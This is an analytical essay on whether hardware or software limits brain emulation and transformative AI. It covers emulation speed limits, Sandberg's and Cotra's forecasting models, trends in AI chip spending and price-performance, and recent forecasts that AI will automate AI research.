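Fugaku is about 38,000 times as fast as the 11.5-teraFLOP/s computer that Djurfeldt's group used, but the slowdown fell only 186-fold, even though the mouse model has fewer neurons. Much of the extra computing power went into simulating each neuron in more detail, with hundreds of compartments instead of six.

The macaque model, which treats each neuron as a single point, comes from Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues' *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025). Their largest run was a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. For bigger networks, they had four GPUs build their share of the connections as if thousands of others were doing the same. From these trials they concluded that JUPITER, a European exascale supercomputer, could hold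 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. The trials test memory and setup time but can't show how fast the network would run, because the four GPUs can't exchange spikes with the missing ones. Golosio and colleagues name that exchange as the main bottleneck for simulations of this kind.

GPUs have already run networks the size of a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites a 2024 simulation that ran simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It was roughly 120 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one day of brain activity would have taken about four months.

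Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that such slowdowns had more to do with research habits than with any inherent limit. Researchers pick the largest model that fits on their computer and simulate only a few seconds, which is enough to compare with an experiment. A smaller model would run faster, until communication became the limit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expected even early emulations to run close to real time.

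That seems reasonable, because neurons are slow. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, a chip that runs at 2 billion cycles a second has 200,000 cycles for each step, so its clock is easily fast enough for real-time emulation. Going much faster than real time is harder. The record speedup of 22.7 means the Graphcore chips finished each step in 4.4 microseconds. Neuroscientists would like a hundredfold speedup so that they can study learning over hours or days, which would leave one microsecond per step. Light travels 300 meters in that time, and signals in cables travel less. A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as the patch of cortex, so an emulation would probably fill a large hall, and a signal's round trip across it could take most of the microsecond.

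Specialized chips can help, but they restrict what a researcher can simulate. A BrainScaleS-2 chip, which imitates neurons with analog circuits, has room for 131,072 synapses. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that simulating even their small patch of cortex would need more than 2,000 such chips.

### What will arrive last?

Brain emulation needs more than hardware. In Sandberg's 2014 model, it also had to wait for a method of scanning a brain and for enough neuroscience to turn the scan into working software. In each simulated future, serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years and took about 10 years, give or take 10. Neuroscience was much harder to predict, so Sandberg gave it a spread of 30 years.

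Of the simulated futures that reached emulation, only 2.4% did so before 2040, but a quarter did by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computer prices, one from Koh and Magee and one from Nordhaus.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
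| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% |
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |

The first three rows seem to cover only the futures in which emulation arrives, which is why neuroscience appears to become the main obstacle when the price data changes. With Nordhaus's data, hardware never becomes good enough in 51% of all futures, and it arrives last in 32% of the remaining 49%. Hardware is therefore the obstacle in about two thirds of all futures, and the same calculation with Koh and Magee's data gives a similar share.

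The model probably exaggerates hardware's share. It assumes that neuroscientists will eventually succeed, while it allows hardware progress to stop for good. Its percentages also depend heavily on Sandberg's own guesses, as he warns. In other respects the model is too optimistic about hardware. It multiplies a budget by price-performance and assumes that an emulation needs proportionally more computing power to run faster, so it leaves out memory, communication and serial speed. It also leaves out the cost of electricity, although in some of its futures a single emulation would use more electricity than the world now produces.

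How much warning people get before human brain emulation depends on whether the hardware or the neuroscience is ready last. If hardware is last, researchers will already have emulated the brains of smaller animals, and everyone will be able to see that only a bigger computer is missing. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after decades without apparent progress.

### Is hardware the constraint today?

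Current specialists mostly think that brain emulation is limited more by data than by computing hardware. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies the main barrier as the need for "more and higher quality experimental data", ahead of hardware and algorithms. The full report reaches the same conclusion and adds that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

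The best evidence comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its connections in 1986, and a simulation of its nervous system fits easily on one modern GPU. Models based on the map can reproduce some of the worm's behaviors, but nobody has produced a faithful emulation. The map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't fully determine how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change. One analysis suggests that a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings of the worm's neurons as exist, but a faster computer can't supply them.

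The mouse cortex results suggest that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, but Arkhipov told GeekWire that running such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. The mouse model can't learn by rewiring its own connections, and it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny on the plan to use JUPITER for a network of human size. He says researchers may manage simulations as big as a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain."

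More money could speed up some of the missing work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years. A hundred microscopes could presumably do it in one year. The larger cost in that estimate was $7 billion to $21 billion for paying people to check the tracing of each neuron, but software is now taking over much of that work. Maximilian Schons, who wrote the essay and led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, thinks that mapping a whole mouse brain could now take about five years and $100 million. He expects a human brain emulation in the next few decades.

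Other research is also limited by serial speed. The changes in synapses that underlie long-term memory take hours or days, so an experiment that follows them takes at least as long. The imaging methods that can trace every connection destroy the tissue, so a researcher can map a given brain only once. A laboratory with more money can run more experiments at the same time, but if each result determines what to try next, it still has to run those experiments one after another.

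Hardware could still limit brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that a cluster on the scale of xAI's Colossus could run a human emulation with five compartments per neuron, if the links between chips don't slow it down too much. But nobody knows whether five compartments are enough. If an emulation needs hundreds, or has to track chemistry inside the cell, hardware could become the main obstacle again. Better data on small animals would help settle how much detail is needed. The lack of such data therefore also prevents anyone from calculating how large a computer a human emulation needs.

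### If the software arrives last

If hardware is ready first and the project then spends decades on scanning and neuroscience, computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that if software arrives last, its owners can run it on a large scale almost immediately, because the necessary hardware is already cheap.

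If price-performance grows 49% a year, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ operations per second around 2030. If such a machine can run one emulation, but neuroscientists need until 2050 to write the software, price-performance will have improved about 2,800-fold by then. The same $1 million would run about 2,800 copies at about $360 each, so even the first emulation would cost less than Moravec's $1,000.

Sandberg's model measures the same effect by counting how many emulations $1 million can run when the technology arrives. If hardware comes last, $1 million runs between a thousandth of an emulation and one, because a single copy costs $1 million to $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most typical results are below 1,000 copies, but the upper quartile reaches several billion. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, which combine an unexpectedly simple brain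 with a very late breakthrough.

These numbers assume that operations per second are the only cost. If an emulation needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, and hardware still has the same ratio of memory to processing speed as an H100, $1 million would pay to run a few dozen copies in 2050 rather than 2,800. A rush to buy hardware could also raise its price, as demand for AI did in 2026.

Using the hardware for 2,800 copies to run a single mind 2,800 times as fast would be much harder, because the steps of the simulation must run one after another. Each step of a tenth of a millisecond would have to finish in 36 nanoseconds, which is about 70 clock cycles on a GB200 and the time light takes to travel 11 meters. The Graphcore chips took over 100 times as long per step to simulate less than a millionth of a brain. Without a very different kind of computer, cheap hardware would mostly allow more minds,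 and perhaps make each one modestly faster.

Many copies could still get a lot done by working on separate problems, or on separate parts of one problem. But Amdahl's law applies to teams too. If a twentieth of a project consists of steps that must be done in order, 2,800 copies would finish it at most 20 times as fast as one copy. To beat that limit, they would need to think faster or shorten the sequence of steps.

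## What does the choice of measure mean for forecasting transformative AI?

A brain emulation would start with everything its original had learned, but an AI system that learns from data has to be trained first, which takes far more computation than running it for a day or a year afterward. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom mostly asked how many operations per second a mind needs while it thinks, so their dates were for running a mind rather than training one. (Moravec did expect factories to train robots on larger computers, but his dates were for the smaller computers that would run them.) People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, now usually start with the computation needed for training.

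### From a rate to a total

A developer can supply the operations that training needs with more chips or with more time:

training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a mind runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the 16-bit peak of one H100. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so if it learns as efficiently as a person, training it takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. Today's systems need far more examples than a child does, so the table also includes a training run a million times larger.

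| Task | Operations | H100s at peak speed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the mind in real time | 10¹⁵ per second | 1 | $26,000 |
| Train it in 100 days, with a human lifetime's operations | 10²⁴ | About 120 | $3 million |
| Train it in 100 days, with a million times as many | 10³⁰ | About 120 million | $3 trillion |

Real training runs reach less than half of peak speed, so a developer would need two or three times as many chips as peak speed implies. Even at peak speed, the largest run would take six times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount sold at roughly 20 million H100s. The finished mind would still run on one chip, so a forecaster who asked only when that chip became affordable would conclude that the hardware had been ready since 2022. A developer who could pay for the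 largest run could use the same chips to run 120 million copies as soon as it ended.

In 2017 the author of the blog Bayesian Investor made an early attempt to forecast training separately from hardware. He guessed that raising an AI to the level of a five-year-old takes one to three years of brain-equivalent computing, and that developers would need tens to thousands of trials to find an AI that can develop to an adult's level. If brain-equivalent hardware costs $100 an hour, one trial costs $0.9 million to $2.6 million, and 10 to 1,000 trials cost $9 million to $2.6 billion. So hardware can be cheap enough to replace a worker while the search for the software is still too expensive for most buyers. He expected 10 to 30 years between the first use of brain-equivalent hardware and human-level AI, which he thought was most likely to arrive in the mid to late 2030s.

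### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when somebody would be able to afford the training run that produces transformative AI. Her model compares two quantities:

affordable training run = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

required training run = requirement with 2020 methods / improvement in algorithms since 2020

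Cotra estimated the requirement with 2020 methods from six comparisons with biology. The smallest multiplies a brain's speed by the time a person takes to grow up, which gives about 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest adds up the computation of all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The others mostly estimate how much training a neural network would need if it ran about as fast as a brain. Cotra didn't know which was right, so she weighted them and combined them into a probability distribution.

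The model's "FLOP per dollar" is a total rather than a speed. It depends on price-performance and on how long a chip stays in use. In 2022 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, according to Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. An H100 that costs $26,000 and runs at its 16-bit peak for three years gives

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 95 million seconds / $26,000 = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

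That is close to her figure, though it ignores electricity, the rest of the computer and the gap between peak and achieved speed.

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her overall median for transformative AI was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in August 2022. She also corrected her hardware prices, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the rents she had assumed, and programs achieved about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together, these corrections lower the starting price by a factor of 6 to 14, equal to six to nine years of progress at the rate she expected prices to fall. Errors of that size in the starting price are easy to make and are unrelated to the brain.

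To test how much the economic inputs matter, Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced several of them with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. About 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, had answered similar questions there.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of computing halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
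| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Training requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050, later 2040 | About 2090 |

Both columns use Cotra's distribution for the training requirement, so the gap of 40 or 50 years between the medians comes entirely from different assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms. Hadshar found that the growth of spending made the largest difference. A simplified calculation that ignores better algorithms shows why. Training runs reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 2035 with Cotra's numbers and in 2066 with the superforecasters'. If Cotra had kept spending at $1 billion and let only the price of computing fall, her date would have been 2045.

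By 2023, both computing per dollar and the cost of the largest training run had exceeded the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024, but they had answered a question about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The superforecasters also didn't believe the model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with their own inputs. They put the chance at 3.75%, using the tournament's definition of transformative AI as a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy.

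### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 essay. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. Evolution found human intelligence by blind trial and error. Engineers can skip most of that search, but nobody knows exactly how much, so the 10⁴¹ operations can't be used to estimate what an engineer will need.

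Yudkowsky also objected to projecting the computing requirement from the methods of 2020. Cotra's model assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, but he expected human-level AI to depend on methods that nobody had yet invented, which could change the requirement by an unknown amount at an unknown time. He pointed out that her median was 30 years away, as AI forecasts have tended to be regardless of when people made them, and he suspected that the true date was earlier.

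Yudkowsky presents Moravec's 1988 book as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2010, but Moravec gave that date only for the hardware. This weakens the book as a historical example, though it still supports the narrower point that hardware fast enough by Moravec's estimate arrived years before anyone knew what software to run on it.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied later that month that he used the model to set rough bounds on the date, not to pick a year. If even a very wasteful way of producing a mind becomes affordable within the century, then anyone who expects transformative AI to take several centuries needs to explain why. This defends the model well as an argument against very late dates, but it doesn't help much with the median, which depends on how Cotra weighted comparisons that differ by 17 orders of magnitude.

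Others have replied that finding better algorithms depends on hardware. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games, as evidence for the importance of better algorithms. Bayesian Investor answered that researchers could have found it by trial and error, with the knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020. On this view, forecasters should keep tracking hardware because it determines how many ideas researchers can test. I think this is a good reason to track hardware trends, but it doesn't support using the brain as a yardstick, because the number of experiments researchers can run has no particular connection to the speed of a neuron.

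### How much of the growth did money buy?

Epoch AI's table of chip sales allows a direct test of a forecast that tracks only prices. Buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, which is about 16 times as much. Computing power per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so buyers got about 40 times as much computing power. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplied three quarters of the growth:

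log(15.9) / log(15.9 × 2.5) = 0.75

The same table shows that the split changed from year to year.

| Period | Spending | Computing power per dollar | Computing power bought | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | × 4.1 | × 0.98 | × 4.0 | All of it |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last of 2024 | × 2.5 | × 1.4 | × 3.6 | 71% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last of 2025 | × 1.6 | × 1.8 | × 2.8 | 43% |
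| Whole period | × 15.9 | × 2.5 | × 40 | 75% |

Spending mattered most before the Blackwell chips arrived. The three-quarters figure therefore describes one boom, measured from near its start, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as a constant.

Still, a forecast based on the price trend alone would have been far off. At 49% a year, price-performance takes a little over nine years to improve 40-fold. A forecaster in early 2023 who assumed constant budgets would have expected purchases of computing power to reach their late-2025 level only in 2032.

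The error is larger for individual training runs. Epoch AI reports that the computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. At that pace, the computation grows a thousandfold in four to five years, whereas with a constant budget it would take 17 years.

Raw speed has been the better guide to these runs because it reflects the budget as well as price-performance. Epoch AI finds that the record for the most powerful AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of tenfold growth in just under two years.

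Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current price trend, increased spending accounts for a little under 60% of the growth since 2024. Epoch AI says signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Rubin.

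Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). That total includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and some of the increase went to higher prices, so the companies didn't necessarily get 118% more computing.

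### What if spending levels off?

The companies that train the largest models can increase their computing power faster than the world total grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chip industry's output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Neither price-performance nor total spending measures this source of growth, which is limited because their share can't exceed 100%.

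After that, fourfold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The five companies' capital spending equaled 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026. If it doubled every year and GDP stayed the same, it would equal GDP in about five and a half years. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI speeds up the economy dramatically.

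Financing could become a problem sooner. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) looks at how Anthropic is paying for its expansion and argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

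A freeze in spending wouldn't stop computing power from growing, because companies would keep adding new and better chips to the ones they own. How much the freeze would slow AI depends on whether progress needs computing power to keep growing or just needs a lot of it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that it needs growth. They use a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model is

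Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where Y is the time horizon, C is the computation used for training, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the computation used for experiments. The positive constant β makes new ideas harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Because of β, steady progress in algorithms requires ever more experiments. In the long run the efficiency of algorithms grows in proportion to the growth rate of E, so a slowdown in computing reduces both C and A. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon.

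OpenAI's computing power and the time horizon of its models have grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held but spending stopped rising and only price-performance improved, the time horizon would double about every 21 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and his coauthors examined a milder case, based on OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth in computing power slows after about 2028. Models would then be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

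To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are almost the same, so differences in ability should come from training computation. Ability rose with computation at a fairly constant rate over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains shrank somewhat at the top. This supports the first equation. It is much weaker evidence for the second, which assumes that AI researchers cannot improve algorithms quickly without more chips.

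*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) takes the other side. In its model,

pace of progress = research productivity × (research computing power)^½

Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of progress, so hardware matters less at any moment. But progress accelerates even if computing power stays constant, because more capable models make research more productive. The model's productivity rises tenfold between an AI that can replace a company's programmers and one that beats top experts in every science. If computing power doubles every six months, the first half of the progress between those two points takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

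The two models differ on whether the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If it does, a freeze in spending could delay transformative AI by many years; otherwise, the delay might be only months once AI does most of the research.

### Price per operation and price per result

A buyer of AI services pays for an answer and doesn't care how many operations it took, so Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score. They recovered price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and matched them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Multiplying the tokens by their price gives the cost of running each benchmark. This includes the cost of the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer, which comparing token prices alone would miss.

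They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on the model's score and the date. The coefficient on the date shows how fast the price falls for a constant score. Their main results exclude any model that an earlier model beat on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
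| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes zero improvement. The rate of price decline also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

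To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can host, so competition keeps their prices close to cost. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Dividing by a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware leaves about a threefold yearly improvement from algorithms. They used an older hardware estimate, but Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year would still give about threefold.

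Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because each new record takes much more computation than the last. If the price of a given result falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. Across all models, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

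Gundlach and colleagues estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending per test. This estimate is less certain than the price declines. It holds for the models that offered the best value, but adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate of progress among the seven models that set new records, though seven are too few to settle the question.

In these results, the date when an ability first appears differs from the date when most people can afford it. The first date depends on the largest budgets for training models and, increasingly, for running them. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when its o3 model attempted ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. If the price of that result falls five- to tenfold a year, it will reach $3 per task in three to four years. With cheaper hardware alone, the same drop would take 17 years.

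The same arithmetic shrinks the gap that divided the older forecasters. If only chips improved, the price of a $2.6 million machine mind would take about 20 years to fall to $1,000. If it fell as fast as the price of a result in these benchmarks, it would take three and a half to five years. That is a large extrapolation from 19 months of data on tests that developers were trying hard to pass. But even if the fall took twice as long, household machines would follow the first affordable ones within a decade.

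Wide use also needs enough chips to serve everyone. Capacity to run AI agents has been growing quickly, but *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Epoch AI expects slower growth. NVIDIA's next chip, the VR200, should have only about 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300, a far smaller gain than the switch to the GB300 brought.

### What current forecasts rest on

Some of the most closely watched forecasts no longer use the brain at all. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks how much AI is already speeding up AI research and when it will be able to take over that research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accounts for hardware through "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute would produce an AI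 that can replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project infers this from the performance of existing systems, rather than from biology as Cotra did, using their time horizons, the speedup they give to programmers, or the revenue they earn.

Extrapolating time horizons avoids Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain as a benchmark. But Lifland and colleagues concede that nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate the speedup, which is at least close to what they want to predict.

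Their forecast dates have changed quickly. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then investigated Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

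All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
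| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several rely on data from one company. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their most important source, and they have no settled explanation for why their earlier model was so wrong.

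Other observers are more cautious. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's 2027 scenario implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's could both be right.

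These forecasts still depend on hardware in a way that an estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't show. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They expected slower growth in training computation to slow progress further, before counting any help from AI systems in doing the research. Their 2027 dates therefore assume that this help outweighs the slower growth in computation.

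It is hard for outsiders to judge how much a shortage of chips would slow AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks from the public version. If AI researchers soon have more good ideas than chips to test them on, the date of transformative AI will depend on how fast Anthropic can get more computing power. If they can learn enough from fewer or smaller experiments, even a sharp slowdown in chip purchases might delay it only slightly.
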